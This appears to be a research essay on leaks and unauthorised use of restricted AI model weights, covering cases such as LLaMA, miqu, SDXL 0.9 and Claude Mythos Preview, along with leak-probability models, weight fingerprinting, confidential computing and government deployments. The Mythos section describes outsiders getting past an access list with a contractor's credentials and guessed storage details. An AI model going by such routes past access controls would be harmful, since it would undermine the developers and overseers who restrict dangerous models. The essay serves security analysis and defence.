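The Stable Diffusion leak gave outsiders almost the same model about five days before the public release. The public version, 1.4, had only "a few extra training steps" beyond the researchers' version 1.3, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Users could also turn off the public version's filter for offensive images. Most of the fake celebrity pictures people made with Stable Diffusion would therefore have been possible without the leak.

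Stability AI used an access list again in June 2023, four months after Meta announced LLaMA, for a larger image generator called SDXL 0.9. Researchers could apply through Hugging Face with an academic email address, and Stability AI planned to release version 1.0 openly in mid-July.

Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* closed the main gap in Meta's licence by explicitly naming model weights and forbidding recipients to "distribute, publish, host, or otherwise make available" any of them. The two licences share much of their wording, including the bans on military use, surveillance and biometric processing. Neither requires recipients to store the files securely or to report a loss.

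SDXL 0.9 also leaked. Before the planned release date of 18 July, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, noted that the model was on torrent sites. It added that some testers and community creators also had early access, so the leaker may not have been an academic who had filled in the form. Civitai also warned about malicious files disguised as SDXL.

Stability AI got at least two leaked copies taken off Hugging Face. A Hugging Face staff member posted a notice like osanseviero's about LLaMA, asking one user to remove the files, and the user deleted them. Another copy's page now shows only the message "Access to this model has been disabled". Civitai later wrote that Stability AI seemed to have quietly opened version 0.9 to everyone. Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, so the takedowns protected the model for a few weeks at most.

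### The leak from a Mistral customer

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reported that the model beat Mistral Medium, the strongest model from the French company Mistral, in some tests, and that in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. People guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

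Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. Mistral had built it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with "a few selected customers". Mistral finished the main training on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, so the customers had the files for at most four months before the leak.

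Mistral's access list was far shorter than Meta's, but its weights still leaked. An employee of an approved company posted the files. Any access list made up of institutions has this weakness, since the developer may never learn the names of most of the people who can copy the weights.

Mistral had at least limited what a leak could expose, because it gave these customers only a quantized copy. Users soon converted the files back to 16 bits, but this couldn't restore the precision lost in rounding. Many users who posted in *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's Hugging Face page, asked Mistral to release the original weights.

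Mensch also described the copy as watermarked. He didn't explain the mark or say whether he had used it to identify the customer. If each customer's copy had a different mark, it was a weight fingerprint, which LLaMA apparently lacked. One user asked whether the leaker had removed the mark by quantizing the model, and another replied that Mistral had quantized it before sending it out. If so, the mark was probably still there when Miqu Dev posted the files. It evidently didn't deter the employee, who may not have known about it.

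Mensch had started the discussion by suggesting on the page that the poster "might consider attribution", and he didn't demand that the files come down. This was easier for him than it would have been for some other developers, because he regarded the model as old and said the company had made good progress since. Most of the users who replied were delighted, though one objected that they were celebrating a stolen model and demanding more from a company that already gave a lot away.

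### Llama 3.1 405B, a day early

There is much less evidence for the early copy of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter sent on the day of the release, reported that the model had "allegedly" appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* dates the official open-weight release to 23 July.

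It is unclear who had the weights beforehand, or whether the copy came from an outside recipient or from Meta. The leak had little practical effect. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, which would take about 18 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Many people who started downloading the leaked copy would have finished only shortly before Meta released the model itself.

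### What the leaked models had in common

Nothing public suggests that anyone broke into a developer's computers in any of the five leaks. The LLaMA and miqu files came from or through approved recipients, and the Stable Diffusion files probably did too, since about 1,000 researchers had them.

Four of the five models, all but Llama 3.1 405B, ran on hardware that ordinary people could afford. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and SDXL 0.9 needed 8. One user ran miqu on a rented server that cost $30 a month. People were also waiting for these models. Users of 4chan got at least four of them early, and a person who posts a model there can expect thanks from others who will try it that evening. OPT-175B would have been little use to most of them because they couldn't have run it.

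Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9 and Llama 3.1 405B leaked when their developers were about to publish the weights, so a leaker could reasonably think they were only bringing the release forward by a few days or weeks. A developer who wants an access list to hold might do better not to promise a public release, although recipients of LLaMA and miqu leaked those models without any such promise.

Neither stricter terms nor a shorter access list was enough on its own to prevent a leak. SDXL 0.9 leaked under a licence that clearly banned sharing, and miqu leaked from among a handful of customers, while Meta's 668 approved entities apparently did not leak OPT-175B. Stricter terms and shorter lists could still lower the risk, but other differences between these models, such as how many people wanted them, were large enough to hide the effect.

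GPT-2 and OPT-175B also came before every leaked model in the table. Far fewer hobbyists ran large models on their own machines in 2019 or early 2022, and the tools for it were worse. Either model might leak if it were released under the same restrictions today.

### Why the table gives no leak rate

Five of the seven releases in the table leaked, or 71%, but we can't use that figure to estimate how often restricted weights leak, because leaks are more likely to be reported. A leak produces forum posts, news articles and sometimes a takedown notice. When a release holds, there is usually nothing to report, and few developers announce that their weights haven't leaked. The table would be the same if another 93 restricted releases had held without being reported, and the true rate would then be 5%.

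Incident catalogues don't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database generally lists an event only after someone has reported it elsewhere, and it doesn't list releases in which nothing went wrong.

"Held" can only mean that no copy turned up in public, because some leaks stay secret. A researcher may give the files to a friend at another university, or an intelligence service may copy them from a laboratory's server, and neither has any reason to post them publicly. GPT-2 and OPT-175B could both have leaked in this way.

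Measuring a leak rate would require listing restricted releases before knowing whether they leaked, then following them all for the same length of time. The closest comparison is between Meta's OPT-175B and LLaMA, which were released within a year of each other to the same kinds of applicant, under non-commercial licences and through download links. LLaMA leaked in about a week, while OPT-175B had apparently not leaked after ten months. Two releases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that outcomes can differ a lot under nearly the same procedure.

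Known leaks can show a developer how an access list might fail, but without a count of the releases that held, they don't show how likely it is to fail. SDXL 0.9 leaked despite a clear ban on sharing, and miqu leaked although it had gone to only a short list of business customers.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 outsiders got past an access list for a hosted model. Anthropic considers Claude Mythos Preview powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, so it offered the model only to selected partners, about forty according to Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI*, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced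 the partner programme. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used that person's credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with large AI companies, had revealed some details of how Anthropic stored its other models online, and the group used these to guess the location of Mythos. If this account is right, Anthropic's system accepted a genuine login without properly checking whether its owner was allowed to use Mythos. The contractor was outside the forty organisations but could already log in to Anthropic's systems, so the published list did not cover everyone with some form of access.

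The group could send requests to Mythos and read its answers, and reportedly also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The source said they used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The company said it had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment. Landymore instead reports that Anthropic denied there was evidence of any unauthorised access, but The Decoder and SiliconANGLE both give the narrower version, which fits better with an open investigation.

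None of these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights. Without them, its members could not run Mythos on their own machines, retrain it to remove its refusals, or share it by torrent. Anthropic could therefore end their access by cancelling the contractor's credentials or moving the model. Meta could not do the same with LLaMA, because people who downloaded the weights had their own copies.

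But a developer can revoke only the access it knows about. The group had been using Mythos regularly when Bloomberg published its article. Fortune (2026) wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but it was citing Bloomberg, so its information may have been two days old. Meta had a similar delay in March 2023, when the leaked download link kept working for more than a day. Revoking access also doesn't delete answers users have already saved, so if the group had asked Mythos for ways to break into a bank's software, it could have kept them after its account was closed.

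Legitimate users can also lose access to a hosted model. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that a US export order in June 2026 shut down versions of Mythos other than the preview. Some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. If ENISA had held a copy of the weights, the order might have made using them unlawful, but the model would still have run.

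## How leak risk grows with the number of recipients

Nobody knows how often restricted weights leak, partly because people report leaks but not the releases that don't leak. Simple probability can still show how fast the risk grows as a developer adds recipients.

Suppose n people hold a copy of the weights, and each has the same probability p of leaking it within a year, regardless of what the others do. Each holder has a 1 − p chance of not leaking that year, so the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses a p of 0.1%, at which a single holder would leak about once in a thousand years.

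| Holders | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

The 0.1% is illustrative, since nobody has measured p for model weights. The other calculations below are also illustrative, except those with a named source.

When the risk is small, it is close to n times p, so a list twice as long is about twice as risky. Time has the same effect as list length, so a hundred people holding the weights for ten years carry the same risk as a thousand people holding them for one year.

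### Who counts as a holder

The formula should count everyone who can copy the files. If a developer sends weights to 20 institutions and 50 people at each can copy them, there are 1,000 holders and the risk is 63%. Counting only the institutions would give a risk of 2%. In the Mistral leak, Mistral had approved the customer, but one of the customer's employees posted the model.

The count should also include machines, because someone who breaks into a laboratory's server or finds an old backup can copy the weights without help from staff. A developer can list the accounts that can read a file on its own servers, but it usually has to rely on recipients to report who can read the copies it sent them.

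### How little follows from one leak

LLaMA leaked about seven days after Meta announced it. If the risk was the same every day, the best single estimate of the average time to a first leak under those conditions is also seven days. But because that estimate rests on one leak, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 days to about 277. An average of 277 days would still give a 2.5% chance of a leak in the first week, and an average of just under two days would give a 2.5% chance of no leak that week.

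Estimating p from this requires the number of holders, which Meta never gave for that week. If all 4,000 approved researchers had the files from the first day, p was between about 0.03% and 5% a year. If only 400 had them, both figures would be roughly ten times higher. The list also grew as Meta approved people, so the average number of holders was lower than the final number. People discuss LLaMA because it leaked, so an estimate based on it will tend to be too high for restricted releases in general.

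### Unequal holders and shared causes

Some recipients are more likely to leak than others, and a single careless one can account for most of the risk. Suppose 99 recipients each have a 0.01% chance of leaking and one, with an unprotected shared server, has a 10% chance. The total risk is about 11%, and removing that recipient lowers it to about 1%. Vetting could therefore reduce the risk substantially if it identified the unprotected server.

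The risk also depends on the model. Meta had approved 668 entities for OPT-175B by late July 2022, and no leak was known by early March 2023. If every holder of either model had been equally likely to leak on any given day, there would have been about a 16% chance that a single leak would be of LLaMA in its first week rather than of OPT-175B in those seven months, assuming 4,000 people had LLaMA from the start. With 400 people, the chance would have been 2%. So LLaMA's holders were probably more likely to leak, which makes sense given how many hobbyists wanted a model they could run. But this is weak evidence, because the comparison became obvious only after LLaMA had leaked.

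Holders also share suppliers. Suppose every holder stores the weights with the same cloud company, and there is a 5% chance in a year that somebody breaks into it. If each of ten holders also has a separate 0.1% chance of leaking the weights that year, the total risk is 5.9% instead of 1%, and shortening the list can't bring it below 5%.

Shared attitudes can also raise the chance of leaking for many people at once. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* contrasts two views of Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. Nobody the author spoke to in the US intelligence community called him a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company thought more than 90% of employees there would. An intelligence agency that hires from Silicon Valley may therefore get many people with a higher p.

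Suppose p, the chance that any one holder leaks the weights, is either zero or 0.2%, with equal odds, depending on whether people in the field disapprove of leaking. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 holders is 43%, down from 63% when p is known to be 0.1%. The drop offers limited reassurance because the actual risk is either zero or 86%, and the developer doesn't know which.

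### Well-meaning leakers and deterrence

A leaker may think the world would be better off with the files. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) derive the same formula for people who all want to do good and judge independently whether to act. In their example, the action is harmful, but each person's estimate of its value contains a random error about as large as the harm. Each person has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea, so with four people the chance that at least one will act is about 50%.

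Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should defer to the group or to existing rules, even when they privately disagree. They also calculate that people who understand the problem should require stronger evidence for acting when the group is larger. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* develops this into an objection. A thoughtful person's decision matters only if everyone else has held back, which is evidence that acting is a mistake. So it isn't rational to act only on one's own impression in such a group, and p should fall as n grows. This may describe careful researchers at neighbouring laboratories, but it probably does little to restrain someone who wants to impress people on 4chan.

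Fear of punishment, which depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught, could also lower p. *Can Technology Prevent Leaks* (2015), an essay about leaks of US government secrets, argues that the expected penalty is often too small to deter anyone, even though the law provides for serious punishment. Recipients of LLaMA had even less to fear, given that Meta never publicly penalised anyone.

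The value of p also changes over time. The temptation to leak a model is probably strongest in the first few weeks, when outsiders are most eager to try it, and it largely disappears once something better is openly available. But carelessness may become more of a problem as files end up on backups and on the laptops of people who have changed jobs. Leaking model weights takes only a torrent program, and Just Security notes that the internet has made secrets harder to keep because leakers no longer need to persuade a newspaper to publish.

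### Grimes's model of conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used nearly the same formula to estimate how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. He wanted to show, for example, that the moon landings could not have been faked, because too many people would have had to keep quiet.

Grimes also calculates 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of conspirators, but he treats it as the average number of exposures per year. The chance of exposure within t years is then 1 − e^(−t × that number). His method gives nearly the same answer for short lists, but for 1,000 holders with a p of 0.1%, it gives a 47% chance of a leak in the first year instead of 63%.

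The difference is more serious for very large groups. Grimes's yearly rate can never exceed one, so his model takes at least three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, however many people are involved. He gives 3.68 years for a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants and 3.17 years for 714,000 people suppressing a cure for cancer. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) measures time in weeks, which reduces the minimum to three weeks. At its weekly p, the cancer-cure secret would last only about 56 weeks. The simple formula gives the same answer in weeks as in years, so it is better for access lists.

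Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had by then had at least a 50% chance of exposure:

| Scandal | People involved, by Grimes's count | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics scandal | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

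Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called Grimes's head counts guesswork, since the 30,000 used for PRISM was the NSA's entire workforce and perhaps only hundreds or tens of people were involved. If 300 people knew about PRISM, Grimes's method gives a p one hundred times higher. Grimes had deliberately chosen large counts to get a low p and give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

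Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, objects that Grimes used only exposed conspiracies, so his sample may be biased. He also argues that the relevant number is how many people were in a position to find out, which has little to do with the size of the institution. Grimes had acknowledged the possible bias but thought his other cautious assumptions outweighed it. That defence may work for his argument about conspiracies, where a low estimate of p is the cautious choice, but a developer sending out weights needs to avoid underestimating p.

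One of Hagen's other objections doesn't apply to weights. He points out that confessions and rumours often fail to expose a conspiracy because nobody knows whether to believe them. Anyone can run leaked weights to see if they work, and Presser could show that the LLaMA torrent was genuine by comparing checksums.

Grimes's original equation also contained an error, which Robbins considered a much bigger problem than the inputs. nmrqip (2016) noted in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that for a shrinking group the equation let the total chance of exposure fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the risk over the whole period. His conclusions did not change because they were based on groups of constant size. The risk for a growing access list should be added up in the same way. If a list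 grows steadily from zero to 1,000 holders over a year, the average is 500 and the risk at a p of 0.1% is 39%. Using the final count would give 63%.

The LLaMA leak fits poorly with Grimes's values of p. Even if 4,000 people had the weights from the first day, his highest value gives only about a 2% chance of a leak within a week, and his lowest gives 0.03%. The most likely explanation is that LLaMA's recipients were much more willing to leak, or much more careless, than government employees who could lose their careers or go to prison.

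### What technical measures change

A developer can try to lower p, lower n, or prepare for what happens after a leak. The table shows what three technical measures do.

| Measure | Effect on p | Effect on n | Use after a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight fingerprints | Lower if holders know about them and fear being traced | None | Can identify the recipient whose copy leaked |
| Encrypted weights on verified hardware | Lower, since a copied file is useless without the key | Lower, if few people can get at the decrypted weights | Little, once decrypted weights are out |
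| Hosted access | Depends on the developer's security | Lower, since users never hold the weights | Little, if the weights themselves get out |

### Weight fingerprints

In a common method of fingerprinting, the developer gives each recipient's copy a little extra training so that a secret phrase produces a particular answer. If a model later turns up online, the developer tries the secret phrases on it to identify whose copy it is. Another method is to train each copy on a few chosen texts and later check whether a suspect model assigns those texts unusually high probability. To tell 1,000 recipients apart, each mark needs at least 10 bits of information, and in practice more, so that a damaged mark isn't mistaken for an innocent recipient's.

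A useful mark has to survive what people normally do to a leaked model. People fine-tuned and quantized LLaMA within days of its leak. *EverTracer* (2025) reports tests in which researchers marked models with several existing methods and then fine-tuned them on three sets of instructions, the largest with 52,000 examples. Detection of one older type of mark, HashChain, fell to nearly zero. Another, IF, survived better overall but disappeared completely from some versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Marks based on memorised texts were generally more reliable.

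*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a way to generate the marking weights from a text prompt, which could make it easier to give every recipient a different mark. These marks remained readable after quantization, and most of the tested models also kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. In both papers, the developers tested their own methods, so independent tests might give worse results.

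A fingerprint, like the signed link in the LLaMA torrent, can show whose copy leaked but not who leaked it. It lowers p only insofar as holders worry about being traced. If warning holders about the fingerprint cut p from 0.1% to 0.05%, the yearly risk with 1,000 holders would fall from 63% to 39%. A fingerprint that nobody knows about doesn't lower p and only helps the investigation.

### Encrypted weights on verified hardware

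A developer can also send out weights in encrypted form and release the key only to a machine it trusts. This uses confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator can't read. In a first step called attestation, the machine's hardware produces a signed statement listing its chips and the software it is running, and the developer's key server compares this with an approved list. If the statement matches, the server sends the key and the machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the encrypted files as inert until they reach such a machine.

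The protection has to cover both the main processor and the graphics processor, since the weights pass through both. According to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to support confidential computing. Companies have begun to use this commercially. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service, Model Vault Encrypted, in which the cloud operator cannot read the memory of the machine running the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks for such systems.

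All 1,000 people at the 20 institutions might still be able to copy the encrypted files, but they couldn't use them without the key. If two administrators at each institution could reach the decrypted weights, n would be 40 and the yearly risk about 4%. The developer could also refuse to issue new keys to an institution it no longer trusted, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

But the approach depends on the hardware and the approved software, so a serious flaw in either could expose every recipient's copy at once. This is the shared-supplier problem again, and a shorter list wouldn't help much. The approach also makes some research harder. A researcher can run the model but needs developer-approved software to examine or retrain the weights, and each extra permission makes the weights harder to protect.

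### Hosted access

With hosted access, only the staff of the developer and its cloud provider, and anyone who breaks into their systems, can copy the weights. A developer can add a thousand customers without enlarging this group, as long as its interface doesn't let them copy the weights. In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it gave the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only to its partner Microsoft and offered others access through an API, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

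The US research institute RAND (2024) concluded that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so developers can put the weights behind interfaces that make copying difficult. It also noted that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to detect.

The developer's own employees also add to the risk of a leak. If 100 of them can copy the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the yearly risk is 9.5%, the same as from a gated release to 100 outsiders who are equally likely to leak. RAND therefore advised AI companies to reduce how many people are authorised to access the weights and to set up insider-threat programmes.

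## Restricted government models since 2025 and who holds their weights

RAND's advice to reduce how many people can copy a model's weights also matters for governments, because some now run restricted models on their own machines. Restricted models are versions meant only for approved users, often with fewer refusals. The LLaMA case applies directly only if those users receive files they can copy. An agency that sends requests to a hosted model can still misuse the answers or lose a password, but its staff can't put the weights on a torrent.

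Developers publish much more about what their government models do than about where the weights are stored, but their announcements are enough to classify the main cases by who holds the weights, with some gaps.

### Hosted models for agencies and cyber defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 as a set of models built only for US national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them, and only people working in classified environments could get access. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the product, that the models can run in top secret settings.

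Anthropic also wrote that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". An ordinary chatbot may decline to summarise a document marked secret because it can't distinguish an analyst from someone who stole the document. A model that refused such requests would be nearly useless to an intelligence agency.

Anthropic doesn't say in its Claude Gov announcement who runs the machines, whether agencies can copy the weights, or how many agencies use the models. It probably doesn't give agencies the weights. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported in 2025 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI let customers run its latest models on their own premises. DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes Anthropic as relying on government contractors to meet the security requirements of intelligence and defence work. The most likely arrangement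 is therefore that agencies send requests to models in a contractor's classified cloud. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out publicly in early 2026, so the agencies using Claude Gov now may differ from those of 2025.

ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI's main government service, also leaves the weights with a cloud provider. OpenAI announced it in January 2025, and agencies use it through their own accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They control their data and settings but don't receive the model.

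The restricted cyber models of 2026 appear to work the same way. Anthropic limits its Mythos models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, to vetted organisations. OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. When OpenAI announced the model in September 2026, it said it planned to expand access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a program called Daybreak. A Daybreak member gets a more permissive service, and OpenAI can tighten it again for everyone at once. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview showed that outsiders can get into such a service with a borrowed login, which is a different failure from the leak of LLaMA's weights.

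### Gemini in the customer's building

Google sells versions of its Gemini models that run on machines in the customer's own building. One version stays connected to Google, and the other is air-gapped, meaning its network has no connection to the internet. The air-gapped version became generally available in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that it had US government authorisation for Secret and Top Secret missions. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* specifies that the authorisation covers both levels for intelligence agencies and Top Secret work for the Department of Defense.

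The weights are on the customer's premises, but Google designed the connected version so that the customer can't read them. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says the customer buys and maintains Google-certified hardware, while Google supplies and manages the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which use the protected memory described in the previous section. The customer reaches it through two local interfaces, one for sending chat requests and one for listing the available models. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* adds that Google protects the weights with remote attestation. That page calls the hardware "Google-managed", which seems to conflict with the customer maintaining it. Google may mean that its software controls machines the customer owns.

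Cirrascale, which supplies these systems, makes a stronger claim. In an article reposted on longform.social, its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says that the model is stored in memory and never on a hard drive, and that the machine turns itself off if anybody intrudes, which erases the model. Driggers is describing a product his company sells, and the machine must still load the weights from somewhere when it starts, presumably an encrypted file. If the design works, a dishonest administrator would find no usable folder to copy, whereas every LLaMA recipient had one.

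Google has published less about how it protects the air-gapped version. Google's staff can't check a disconnected machine from outside before releasing a key, so the check would have to happen inside the customer's network. Shirodkar quotes an Nvidia executive who mentions confidential computing for the platform as a whole, which suggests the air-gapped version has it too.

Sealed weights would have prevented much of the research Meta wanted LLaMA's recipients to do. They restrict most government customers less. Shirodkar recommends that these customers let Gemini look up passages in their own documents, which he says removes the need to retrain it. An analyst who wants a summary of 500 reports also doesn't need to examine the model's weights.

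### Models on government machines

The clearest handover of weights took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. By its own account, OpenAI had shared the weights of its closed models only with Microsoft as of 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes a later agreement in which the company committed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory.

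In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived there with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a model called o3. This account is from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Briefcases can't be forwarded the way Meta's emailed link could, but they protect the weights only until someone installs them.

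Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on a classified network on Venado, which it called "a government computing resource". It shared the resource with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratory wrote that Venado had moved to the classified network "earlier this year", and Keating dates the move to August. If he is right, the weights spent about three months on a less isolated machine. Neither account covers whether the weights were encrypted, who could read them, or whether OpenAI had relaxed o3's refusals for weapons research.

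Scientists at all three laboratories can use o3, but they may not all be able to copy it. Los Alamos can host its own copy and give users access to it, just as OpenAI does for the public with ChatGPT. In that case, the people most able to leak the weights would be Venado's administrators, and their number is not public.

France has gone further in putting models on state machines. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry awarded the Paris company Mistral a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reports that the agreement covers the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's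 hydrographic service. Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models on defence data.

AMIAD, the AI agency of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, oversees the agreement. It signed an earlier one with Mistral in March 2025. According to the ministry, Guillaume Lample, Mistral's scientific director, signed for the company. Two years earlier, as a researcher at Meta, Lample had said on Twitter that LLaMA's weights were open and available. An employee of one of Mistral's customers also leaked the company's miqu model. The terms governing copies under the French agreement are not public.

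The number of copies could grow. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists robotics and embedded systems, meaning computers built into other equipment, among the subjects of the company's joint research with the ministry. A robot that has to work without a radio link needs its model, probably a small one, on board. If the French army lost such a robot, whoever found it would also have the weights, though they might be encrypted.

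Defense Llama is a less worrying case because most of it is already public. Scale AI, an American data company, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and other material. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the model is available only in controlled US government environments through Donovan, Scale's software platform. Scale trained it to answer defence questions that an ordinary chatbot might decline, such as how an adversary might plan an attack on a US base.

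Scale AI says that Donovan runs on classified and air-gapped networks and that customers can choose how to host their models. Scale AI's *Scale Public Sector* lists support for SIPR, which carries US secret material, and JWICS, which carries top secret material. Scale doesn't say on these pages how many institutions use Defense Llama or whether they can copy it. A leak of Defense Llama would make only Scale's fine-tuning newly public, because anyone can already download the Llama model it is built on.

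| Model | Who controls the machines? | Can the institution copy the weights? | How many institutions? | Relaxed refusals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Gov | Not public, probably a cloud contractor | Not public, probably not | Several agencies, number not public | Yes, for classified material |
| ChatGPT Gov | Microsoft | No | Not public | Not public |
| Gemini, connected | The customer owns them, Google manages the software | Google has designed it to prevent this | Not public | Not public |
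| Gemini, air-gapped | Customer's site, details not public | Probably much the same | Not public | Not public |
| o3 at Los Alamos | Los Alamos | Not public, but the files are there | Three laboratories | Not public |
| Mistral's models in France | The French state | Not public | The ministry and its affiliated bodies | Not public |
| Defense Llama | Varies with the customer's choice | Not public | Not public | Trained to answer military questions |
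| Mythos and Daybreak | The developer or its cloud provider | No | Not public in full | Yes in Daybreak, for cyber work |

A government has good reasons to want its own copy of a model's weights. It can keep secret documents off other people's computers, and it doesn't depend on a supplier that may cut off its access, as happened to the EU's cybersecurity agency with Mythos in June 2026. But once a government has its own copy, the developer can't take the model back.

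### RAND's advice on copies and access

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials. It set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of RAND's measures for weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep an access log, encrypt where possible |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Store weights only on servers, monitor every copy |
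| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let users reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Use confidential computing, limit how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use a completely isolated network, protect weights like top secret compartmented material |

A LLaMA recipient who kept the files on a laptop did not meet RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2). A laboratory with a classified network already meets some of RAND's requirements for SL5, but it would also need eight independent layers of security and new hardware. RAND wrote that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

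RAND recommends gathering all copies of a model's weights on a small number of monitored systems, because most other controls depend on knowing where the copies are. It also warns that a thief can ignore a well-protected copy if a worse-protected one exists elsewhere. If OpenAI sent a model to ten laboratories and nine guarded it perfectly, a foreign intelligence service would target the tenth, however good OpenAI's own security was.

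The experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces make the dispute less important, because people who can use the weights without copying them add much less risk.

Limiting how fast data can leave the machine works on a similar principle. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and the hardware can send out only 10 kilobytes a second. At about four bytes per token, that is enough to serve 50 users at 50 tokens a second each, but copying the weights would take more than three years. The limit does not stop someone from physically stealing the disk. RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits too, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and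 harmful to legitimate work.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) keep the 2024 levels for weights and add a parallel set for the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They note that access to weights can reveal some of those methods, so a stolen model could help a rival build its next one. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee or exploiting careless talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. The framework includes government-standard vetting of staff only at the top two levels, where companies may need a government's help to carry it out.

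### A government list compared with Meta's

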